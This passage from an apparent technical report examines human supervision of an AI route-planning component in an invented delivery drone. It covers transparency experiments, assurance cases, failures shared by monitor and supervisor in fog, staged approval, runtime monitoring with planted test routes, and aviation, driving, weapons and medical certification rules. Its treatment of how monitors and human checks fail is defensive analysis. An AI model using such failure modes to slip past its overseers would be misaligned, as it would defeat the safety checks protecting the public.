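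The Australian students also learned after every mission whether the adviser had been right. Real supervisors rarely get such prompt feedback. If a supervisor accepts a bad route and the aircraft lands safely because the market happened to be closed, the supervisor learns that accepting routes works.

### What happens when people see the reasons

The best-known evidence in favour of transparency comes from Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles, and an agent recommended one plan and a fallback for each mission. In three missions out of eight the recommended plan was wrong, because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Everyone used three versions of the display. Bhaskara gives the results, from which these rates follow:

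| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Response times and workload did not rise. This is about as good a result as a designer could hope for, but people using the best display still accepted 19% of the wrong plans. A drone display that performed equally well would fall far short of the company's 95% target.

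The convoy trial, mentioned earlier for the harm done by one extra item on the display, had a less tidy outcome:

| What the agent displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six | Trust in the agent (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 54.4 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 61.6 |

When the agent gave its reason, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions and did not reject significantly more good ones. Wright and colleagues think the age of the information created ambiguity. A report of fog from four hours ago might no longer be accurate, and nothing on the screen helped people decide whether it was. In a second experiment, participants also received information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

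Bhaskara reviewed five early studies, including these, and found that giving reasons generally improved performance but that adding further detail did not reliably improve it. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) count that review among those that found transparency generally helpful. They also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. The benefit extends beyond students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested a collision-avoidance display with 34 ship navigators. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*,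 a thesis on the same subject, reports effects on awareness and task performance but none on workload.

Much of this improvement, though, may come from people accepting more good advice. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend on automation more. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students completed 200 missions each with an adviser that was wrong a quarter of the time. With a fuller display of its reasoning, they accepted correct advice more often, trusted the adviser more, worked faster and had a lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They had become more willing to agree, much as with display A in the invented example.

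Other experiments have found that transparency can do harm. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In another 2021 study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

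### Why the results differ

Most of these experiments are consistent with the idea that reasons help people reject bad advice when they have information that the machine lacks, although none tested this directly. Mercado's participants knew the commander's intent, and Wright's had messages about road conditions, so they could compare the stated reasons with what they knew. The Australian adviser's mistakes were in its own arithmetic, so students had to check symbols and numbers on a graph against the map, with at most 25 seconds for each mission. Many probably assumed that somebody had already checked a graph that detailed.

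The drone's supervisor is better placed to spot the problem with the Saturday market, because the message "new route crosses the station car park" is useful to someone who knows the market is held there. The same screen would probably help with a subtle error in the storm forecast no more than the graph helped the students. The company should plant both kinds of error in its tests and report the results separately.

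Showing an adviser's confidence often makes no difference because even the less confident advice is right more often than not. In the Australian experiment, the adviser was right 90% of the time when "highly confident" and 60% of the time when "somewhat confident". Students were more suspicious of the less confident advice, so they rejected more of both the bad and the good, with no net gain. Someone unable to check the advice should accept it in both cases, since 60% is still better than even. Showing confidence did help in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice, where low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A drone display that switches between 99% and 90% would give the supervisor no reason to veto anything, but it may still be worth having if "90%" prompts a closer look and the supervisor has information to check.

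In a ship-steering task, Pharmer and colleagues also found no benefit from displaying the software's confidence. Explaining before the task which factors the software took into account did seem to help. People followed its advice more often and steered more safely than in an earlier study. But the software had also changed since that study, and now took account of the collision rules that participants had just learned. They may have followed its advice more often because it better matched their own judgment. The result still gives some support to the earlier advice to explain the component's reasoning in training.

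### Whether the person makes things safer

None of these experiments tests whether there should be a person in the loop at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined that question in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explanations made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so cases where the AI is better are probably more common now.

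An average over all decisions isn't quite the right measure for a supervisor whose job is to catch rare disasters, but the drone company could easily have the same problem. Its requirements allow supervisors to veto up to 10% of good reroutes. If one reroute in 2,000 is bad, that allows about 200 mistaken vetoes for every bad route. A mistaken veto may send the aircraft back towards a storm. If a mistaken veto is more than about 1/200 as dangerous as a flight over a crowd, the supervisors could do more harm than good while meeting every requirement.

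The trial should therefore also run the component unsupervised, on the same routes and with the same planted errors. Testers should weight the results by how often each kind of reroute occurs in service. If the component is safer alone, the company should tighten the limit on mistaken vetoes or make the fallback less dangerous. A better on-screen explanation would not be a suitable response, because the trial would have shown that the supervisor makes the system less safe.

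### Training as a test

Lyons and colleagues propose another way to validate an autonomous system with its users, through training scenarios that get harder as the trainee improves. Early on, the trainer might slow the scenario down, point out information the trainee has missed, or ask why they think the machine acted as it did. The trainer gives less of this help as the trainee becomes more skilled. The scenarios should include conflicting goals, faulty or missing sensor data and poor communication links, so that trainees see the system fail as well as succeed.

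Graded training would fix a weakness in ordinary trials, which may measure little more than unfamiliarity because nobody is experienced with a new system. Experts judge automation better than novices, and graded training is a plausible way to produce experts quickly. It also exposes the system to people who are trying to understand it and will ask questions the test team did not think of. In the drone example, a supervisor who has seen the component misjudge three hills in radar shadow will watch it closely when it assesses a fourth.

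Lyons and colleagues would validate trustworthiness "based on operator perceptions", but perceptions can be a bad guide to merit. In the study by Wright and colleagues, the display with the highest trust score was the one that showed the age of the information. People using it let through more than twice as many wrong suggestions as people using the display with the lowest score. The link between trust and behaviour is also weak. Pharmer and colleagues found only low correlations between how much people trusted the software and how often they followed it. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which people who trusted automation more did not reliably depend on it more.

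Lyons and colleagues want trainees' trust to be accurate, which includes knowing when not to rely on the machine. Testers can measure this by asking trainees before each scenario how likely the component is to choose a good route, then comparing the estimates with what it does, as they would check the component's own confidence figures. If supervisors expect good routes in crosswinds 95% of the time but get them 80% of the time, either the training or the display has misled them. If more training lowers their estimate to 80%, their trust becomes accurate, but the component's performance in crosswinds does not improve.

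Training can therefore prepare people for the acceptance trial but can't replace it. Successes don't count towards the 59 if a trainer gave hints or the trainee had already seen the scenario. The company should also keep the final scenarios from the trainers, because a trainer who knows that the last one involves a Saturday market will probably mention markets during training.

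## Building the argument for approval and keeping it true in use

After its trials, the drone company has simulator logs, proofs about the guard, calibration tables and several hundred recorded vetoes. The assurance case explains how these together support the conclusion that the drone is safe enough to fly, which none of them shows by itself. It should also let a certifier see where that conclusion might be wrong.

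### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed a strict form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts:

- A *claim* states a property of something, such as "the train is safe".
- *Evidence* is a test result, proof or document that establishes a relevant fact.
- An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.
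- A *side claim* states what else has to be true for that step to work. Many assumptions belong here.
- A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence.

Suppose the company claims that supervisors veto at least 99% of bad reroutes, and its evidence is 299 timely vetoes in 299 trials. The argument is the statistical calculation. One side claim is that the planted routes resemble the component's real mistakes. A defeater might be that every trial took place in the morning. The company could run more trials at night, or restrict the claim to morning shifts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes another option, which is to keep the defeater as a *residual doubt*. The company would then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

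Each requirement needs evidence, and its number must follow from a hazard or a higher-level requirement. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives the example of a braking aid for aircraft on the ground, whose neural network looks for "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows the warning to be lost once in 1,000 flight hours. Analysts convert this to a limit of four missed signs in 10,000 flights, then halve it, partly because an average flight passes two signs. The network has 12 images in which to detect a sign, so engineers can calculate the share of individual images in which it may miss the sign.

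That last step depends on a side claim that the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. If they were, and one detection in 12 images were enough, the network could miss 49% of images and still meet a target of two in 10,000. But 12 pictures of one sign in the same glare are nearly identical, so a network that misses the first will probably miss the rest.

The drone company should record the evidence for each requirement, along with the software version tested and the test conditions. It will need the version and conditions whenever it changes the software.

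### A fragment of the drone's case

This invented fragment covers the claim that when the component chooses a route that passes over an occupied site, the aircraft does not fly it. A separate branch of the argument covers the guard around each school, so the sites here are places like the Saturday market. The company argues that the monitor stops nearly all of these routes and that a supervisor using the display vetoes nearly all the rest.

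| Part | Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Misses no more than one bad reroute in 1,000 | 3,000 planted bad reroutes without a miss | Only 30 of them were in fog |
| Display | Shows the route, the sites crossed and the time left within one second, in at least 999 of 1,000 reroutes | 3,000 recorded reroutes without a fault | The recordings come from the depot, which has a good radio link |
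| Supervisor | Vetoes at least 99% of bad reroutes within 34 seconds when the display works | 299 trials, with a different person in each, and no late veto | People knew they were in a trial |

The argument also assumes that nobody supervises more than four aircraft, and that a second rerouted aircraft circles until the supervisor has dealt with the first. The company could defend each row fairly well, but the step that combines them is the weakest part of the argument.

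### When the same fog defeats everything

Multiplying the three failure rates suggests that one bad reroute in 100 million would get through. That figure is wrong partly because it counts the display as a third barrier, when a supervisor can't veto a route that the screen doesn't show. A bad reroute gets through if the monitor misses it and either the display or the supervisor fails. If the failures were independent, that would happen about once in 91,000 bad reroutes.

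They are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one bad reroute in 100 happens in thin fog, which is still within the operational design domain. Besides hampering the monitor and the video, fog makes a crowd hard to see:

| | Clear air | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad reroutes | 99% | 1% | |
| Monitor misses the route | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Display fails to show the danger | 0.01% | 9% | 0.1% |
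| Supervisor misses it on a working display | 0.6% | 40% | 1% |
| Route gets through | 0.00006% | 4.1% | 0.04% |

The averages match the fragment's claims, but about one bad route in 2,400 now gets through, 37 times as many as expected under independence. Nearly all of these failures occur in fog. At one bad reroute per 1,000 flight hours, there would be a dangerous flight every 2.4 million hours, compared with every 91 million under independence.

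For any two barriers, the chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a correction called the *covariance*, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this formula to radiologists who use software to look for breast cancer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why the correction appears even when two teams write programs without contact. Some inputs are harder than others for everybody, and the more the difficulty varies, the more often the programs fail together. Redundancy still helps. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, systems that took a majority vote among three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

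*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who misses 20% of hazards and an AI that misses 30% will together miss 6%, assuming their errors are only weakly correlated. With the same two rates, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

A person is probably a better backup for a model than a second model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to recognise synthetic images. Any two models tended to get the same images right (correlations of 0.66 to 0.84), while people and models overlapped much less (0.26 to 0.34). But a person who sees the machine's answer before deciding can lose this independence, and so can a machine that sees the person's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a medical trial in which a language model listed all of a doctor's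 suggested diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. The drone's screen should therefore not show "route checked" until the supervisor has decided.

Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt a model, they measure how often it and the clinician are wrong on the same cases, by having each assess those cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%, so both would be wrong in 0.71% if their errors were independent. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Such audits need many cases, because at these error rates a pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

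The drone company has far lower error rates, so an audit of ordinary reroutes would be impractical. It can instead test all the parts together in the conditions most likely to make them fail. With the figures above, 59 joint trials in fog would have a 91% chance of revealing at least one route that gets through.

The table also shows that improving the monitor would help mainly in fog. Cutting its misses tenfold in clear air would make almost no difference, but the same cut in fog would prevent about 90% of the dangerous flights. Strigini and colleagues get a similar result in a numerical example. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on easy X-rays lowers the share of cancers missed from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult ones lowers it to 17.1%. An easier option for the drone company is to ground the aircraft in fog, since only about one bad route in 1.6 million gets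 through in clear air.

### Two uses of transparency

In the fragment, transparency supports a human action that the argument relies on. The display shows the market, and the supervisor vetoes the route. The company can count how often this works, and a misleading display will lower the count.

The company may also want to use transparency to persuade the assessor that the component will behave well in cases nobody tested. The assessor would learn how the component weighs storms against occupied sites, find the reason given for each of 1,000 detours sensible, and conclude that the next detour will be sensible too.

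This second use is weaker. The reasons given for 1,000 detours are evidence only about those detours, and only if the reasons are true. Extending them to new situations requires grounds for thinking the component works the same way there, and a learned model may not. Errors are also harder to detect. A display that misleads supervisors causes some trials to fail, and those failures can be counted, but an explanation that wrongly reassures an assessor may go unnoticed until the aircraft meets the untested case.

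Uncertainty estimates are a more modest form of the same evidence. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results in which drone-detection models were less likely to be right when their uncertainty was high. If that held in untested conditions, the component could at least signal when it needed help. But calibration tends to get worse in unfamiliar conditions, and the paper leaves open how much uncertainty should trigger an alert or a fallback.

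The argument for approval is much stronger when the assessor can inspect the whole mechanism. If the drone chooses its route by simply adding up penalties, the assessor can work out which route it would choose for any set of inputs, including ones that never came up in testing. This doesn't show whether the network got those inputs right.

### Bias, and how sure is sure enough

Critics of assurance cases object that people write them to support a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard. The people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. Nancy Leveson has argued that asking engineers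 to show a system is safe invites this kind of bias, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) responds by making it part of the method to search actively for defeaters and record each one with its answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias and untreated hazards among the doubts to consider. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why a doubt was dismissed, so that reviewers can audit the reasoning. These steps help, but someone who wants a case to succeed can still fill it with doubts that are easy to answer. The drone company would do better to have an outside team look for defeaters, and to let that team delay the application.

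Another criticism is that a case can conclude "acceptably safe" without showing how confident its authors are. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one proposed measure, the proportion of doubts raised that have been resolved. A case that scores nine out of ten may still leave a serious doubt unresolved, such as whether the system is safe in fog.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) calculates separate figures for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, a network detected 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. That uncertainty reflects only the sample size, so the method adds more for doubts about data quality. The amount to add is a judgement, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence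 figures to create an illusion of rigour. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that no single number can express confidence in a case, and they leave practitioners to set the thresholds.

Even a rough number is useful for showing how much depends on the argument being right. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an upper limit for the risk of an accident on the next use:

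risk ≤ (confidence in the claim × claimed rate) + (doubt × worst plausible rate)

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in a claimed rate of one in a billion, and thinks the rate is one in 1,000 at worst if the claim is wrong. The limit is then about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would hardly change the limit.

Such doubts are realistic. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis.

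Strigini (2025) suggests adding "backup claims", which state what would still hold if the main claim were wrong. With 90% confidence in a rate of one in ten million and a worst case of one in 100, the limit is about one in 1,000. Suppose the engineers could also show that, if the main claim were wrong, there would still be a 90% chance of a rate of one in 10,000 or better. The limit would then fall to about one in 9,200. For the drone, a backup claim might be that it is light and slow enough that hitting someone would rarely cause serious injury.

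### Starting small

The authority can also limit the harm from a wrong argument by approving the drone in stages. An invented plan might look like this:

| Stage | Conditions | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear daylight, light wind, farmland, one aircraft per supervisor | 830 flights without a dangerous incident |
| 2 | The same weather, the edge of town, two aircraft per supervisor | More flights, with veto and alarm times within their limits |
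| 3 | Full corridor and permitted wind, four aircraft per supervisor | Joint trials in fog, before anyone asks for permission to fly in it |

The figure of 830 comes from *conservative Bayesian inference*, a way of combining what engineers believed before the flights with what happened during them. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a complete probability distribution for the unknown incident rate, which nobody can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a partial belief, consider every distribution that fits it, and keep the least favourable result. If there are no incidents, that result is:

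confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here *n* is the number of flights, *p* is the incident rate the company wants to claim, ε is the lower rate its engineers aimed for, and θ is their confidence beforehand that they achieved it.

Suppose the company wants to claim no more than one dangerous incident in 1,000 flights, from any cause, and its engineers aimed for one in 10,000. The number of incident-free flights needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on how sure they were at the start:

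| Confidence beforehand | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The ordinary 3/p calculation, which uses no prior belief, gives about 3,000. Zhao and colleagues find that 90% prior confidence that a driverless car is 100 times safer than human drivers cuts the miles needed to show it is at least as safe as they are from 275 million to 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

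The table also gives a rough value for the second use of transparency. If inspecting the route penalties raises the assessor's confidence from 80% to 90%, the company saves about 900 flights. If the inspection raised confidence to 95%, the company would need no flights, so the assessor has to be strict about what counts as a reason for raising it.

After one incident, the company would need about 14,600 flights in total, with no second incident, to regain 95% confidence if the best conceivable rate is one in a billion flights. The least favourable assumption is now that a good drone would almost never have an incident, which makes this one strong evidence that the drone is not good. The method also can't support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, however long the drone flies, because the engineers stated no belief about lower rates. The formula treats flights as independent, although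 100 flights in one calm week may be much alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to such cases.

A regulator may care more about the next few months than about a long-run mishap rate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) considers a system that engineers were 92% sure had no dangerous design faults. After any period without a mishap, they can be 95% confident of avoiding one for a further period five times as long. Two safe months would justify that confidence for the remaining ten months of a one-year trial. With 50% prior confidence, the same two months would cover less than two weeks. The period is also shorter for a growing fleet, which flies more in the same time. If the company adds aircraft at a steady rate, one safe year covers about another year and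 a half instead of five. Like the earlier argument for guards, this one suits simple devices better than learned components.

Evidence from one stage only partly carries over to the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a driverless car that has operated through the winter and continues into summer. In its example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Staged approval usually moves from easier conditions to harder ones, so the drone company could seldom assume that the next stage is no more dangerous than the last.

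The evidence about people carries over even less. A supervisor who vetoes every bad route while watching one aircraft may miss many while watching four. During stage 1, the company could give each supervisor one real aircraft and three simulated ones to collect evidence about how supervisors handle the stage 3 workload before anyone depends on them to do so.

### Watching the people as well as the machine

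After approval, the company has to check that the assumptions in its case remain true. Many of them are about people. These triggers are invented:

| What to watch | Assumption | Investigate when |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an alarm to the trained response | 95% start within 15 seconds | More than 5% are late in a month |
| Planted bad reroutes missed or vetoed late | No more than 1% | Four or more in 100 |
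| Good reroutes overruled | No more than 10% | Above 10%, or half the usual rate |
| Share of alarms that are real | As measured in the trials | It falls by a third |
| Aircraft per supervisor | No more than four | Any shift with five |
| Reroutes per aircraft | Two an hour | Above three |
| Detours marked 99% that meet the storm | No more than one in 100 | The rate is clearly higher, over hills or flat ground |
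| Occupied sites missing from the map | Rare | Any that an aircraft flies over |

The overrule rate is hard to interpret on its own. If supervisors used to overrule 6% of good reroutes and now overrule 1%, the explanations may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped checking. Bad reroutes are too rare in real use to show which happened.

The company can plant simulated routes for supervisors to catch during ordinary shifts, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. Suppose it plants 100 routes a month and investigates whenever supervisors miss four or more. If their detection rate fell from 99% to 95%, this would catch the fall in about three months out of four. If the rate stayed at 99%, there would be a false alarm in about one month in 50. The planted route must disappear as soon as the supervisor responds or a real aircraft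 needs attention.

What the company logs also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log of every decision a safety monitor makes, with its inputs, the software version and the operating conditions. Analysts later judge whether each decision was right. The paper shows that if a log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, analysts can make dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use it cautiously.

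Interventions are particularly hard to judge. If a supervisor vetoes a route and the aircraft lands safely, the landing doesn't show that the veto was necessary. The analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the veto by simulating the rejected route and finding out who was beneath it.

The company should also keep counting the cases that both the monitor and the supervisor miss. Amoei and colleagues warn that a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors move to cases that people also get wrong. Training alone doesn't prevent this. In a trial they cite, doctors with 20 hours of AI training lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations.

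### What to repeat after an update

Suppose the company retrains the network that detects clouds and changes nothing else. It can keep some of its evidence:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that the guard keeps aircraft away from schools | Keep, if the guard, aircraft speed and wind limit are the same |
| Proofs about the route penalties | Keep |
| The network's accuracy and calibration | Repeat |
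| The monitor's detection rates | Repeat with the new version's mistakes |
| Tests that displayed reasons are true | Repeat |
| Supervisor trials | Repeat the 59-trial test, and the full 299 if the mistakes look different |
| Joint trials in difficult conditions | Repeat |
| Flights without an incident | Carry over in part |

For the last row, Zhao and colleagues show that confidence in an improvement can reduce the need for testing less than expected. In their example, the old version of a driverless car has gone 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The old version had design evidence before its first mile, while the calculation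 for the new one relies only on the belief that it is no worse. The drone company should therefore collect design evidence for each new version instead of relying on a general impression that it has improved.

Since a 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Its guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against set criteria and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control those risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new submission, as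 long as it follows the protocol. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

A similar plan for the drone could allow retraining on new pictures from the same camera if the new version passes every repeated test in the table. The plan would not cover flights in fog, a fifth aircraft per supervisor or new wording on the display.

Such a plan works best for effects that testers can measure on stored data. Effects on people take longer to measure. Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material change, but accept that this will be hardest where suppliers update often. For example, a retrained detector might make fewer mistakes over hills but more at dusk. It could still meet its average accuracy target while supervisors trained on the old version kept watching for mistakes over hills. The plan should require the company to compare where the two versions fail, tell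 supervisors what has changed, and test them in dusk conditions before installing the update on a real aircraft.

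## What certifiers ask for now

The drone company still needs an authority to accept its case, and authorities ask for different things. Their rules can be compared on four questions: what a system must reveal and to whom, what people are supposed to do, what evidence the authority accepts, and what the maker must do after approval. Several of the newest rules are not yet in force, so the company first has to find out which ones apply.

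### Which rules apply yet

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | Proposed |
| Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper | Proposed, and only guidance |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides how much to put into its own law |
| UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving | Still a draft in treaty law |
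| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | January 2023 version, binding within the Defense Department |
| UK JSP 936 on AI in defence | November 2024 version, binding within the Ministry of Defence |
| Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 at the earliest |
| US guidance on medical devices | Recommendations, some still in draft when issued |

In the EU, the drone would come under aviation law. New aviation rules have to take into account Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, on transparency and human oversight, although these articles don't apply to aircraft directly. EASA responded on November 10, 2025, with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes specifications on AI trustworthiness. They build on Issue 2 of the concept paper, which only covers systems up to Level 2, so they don't cover a drone at Level 3A. EASA plans a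 second proposal to connect these general specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

Proposed Issue 03 does cover the drone, since EASA says it opens the way to operations in which the user is remote or absent. Comments closed in August, but EASA still lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3". SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use machine learning. It mainly concerns how engineers develop the software, so a company that followed it would still have to show that its supervisors can do their job. For now, the drone company would have to settle much of this directly with EASA, which recommends early, non-binding technical talks to avoid late surprises.

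On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted two road-vehicle regulations with the same technical requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) explains that there are two because countries certify vehicles differently. Under Regulation No. 185, one country's authority approves a type of vehicle and the other participating countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

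Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated July 30, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) had both reported that the new rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption.

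Each country decides through its own process how much of the global regulation to adopt, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In the blog post *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the regulation into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN vehicle documents. China has told the UN forum that its national rules are based on the draft but are more detailed (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

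The AI Act's two articles were due to apply from August 2026 to systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The amending law has entered into force, according to a 2026 headline from ERTICO, a European transport partnership. The dates were moved partly because the technical standards were late, including prEN 18229-1, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

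### Four questions, five fields

| | What must be visible, and to whom | What people are for | Evidence | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (EASA, proposed) | Purpose, limits and outputs, to users, organisations and authorities | A workable role with alerts and override; no user at the highest level | Tests and design evidence linked to the safety assessment | Watch for drift, misuse and declining performance |
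| Automated driving (UN) | System status, to users; recorded data, to authorities | Take over on request, or nothing | Safety case, audits, simulation, track and road tests | Monitoring and incident reports |
| Weapons (US) | System status and controls, to trained operators | Judgment over the use of force | Realistic tests and senior review | Retest after changes |
| High-risk AI (EU) | Abilities, limits and outputs, to organisations using it | Oversee, override and stop | Mostly the provider's own assessment | Monitoring, logs and incident reports |
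| Medical devices (US) | Purpose, performance and limits, to clinicians, patients and others | Depends on the device | Clinical performance and tests with users | Reports of harm and control of changes |

### What has to be visible

None of these rules contains all six parts of a checkable requirement, from the audience to the pass mark, although some contain more of them than others.

Directive 3000.09 requires the interface of an autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Because trained operators must be able to understand the interface, testers can't use the software's own engineers as their only operators. The directive does not specify how quickly any of this must happen, and it does not require feedback on status to include the reason for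 an action.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This requirement is hardly more testable than "the system shall be transparent", but the article also lists what the instructions must contain, such as the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm, and how to collect its logs. An assessor can check that these items are present, much as with the IEEE levels. However, the instructions go to the organisation and may not reach the person overseeing the system. Article 14 covers that person, who must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

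One UN driving rule is easy to test in a car. When a user tries to switch the system on, the system has to give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure", as Sidley quotes from the draft. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would have the car continuously show the information a user needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour. These signals show whether the car or the user is driving, but not why the car is doing what it does. That is probably the right priority for someone who may have to take the wheel, because mode confusion is a known danger and reading explanations takes time.

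Japan has proposed front and rear lamps that show people outside the car when the system is driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, about 70% of people surveyed in four countries supported some way to tell automated from manual driving. That support is a reason to consider the lamps, but it isn't evidence that they would make pedestrians safer.

The car has to record safety-relevant data for investigators. A passage on GlobalAutoRegs specifies that the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The manufacturer also has to help others interpret the data. Even so, the record may not show why the car acted as it did. In October 2026, Japan raised this problem about "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's behaviour or find the root cause of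 a crash. Japan proposed identifying the issues before considering new requirements.

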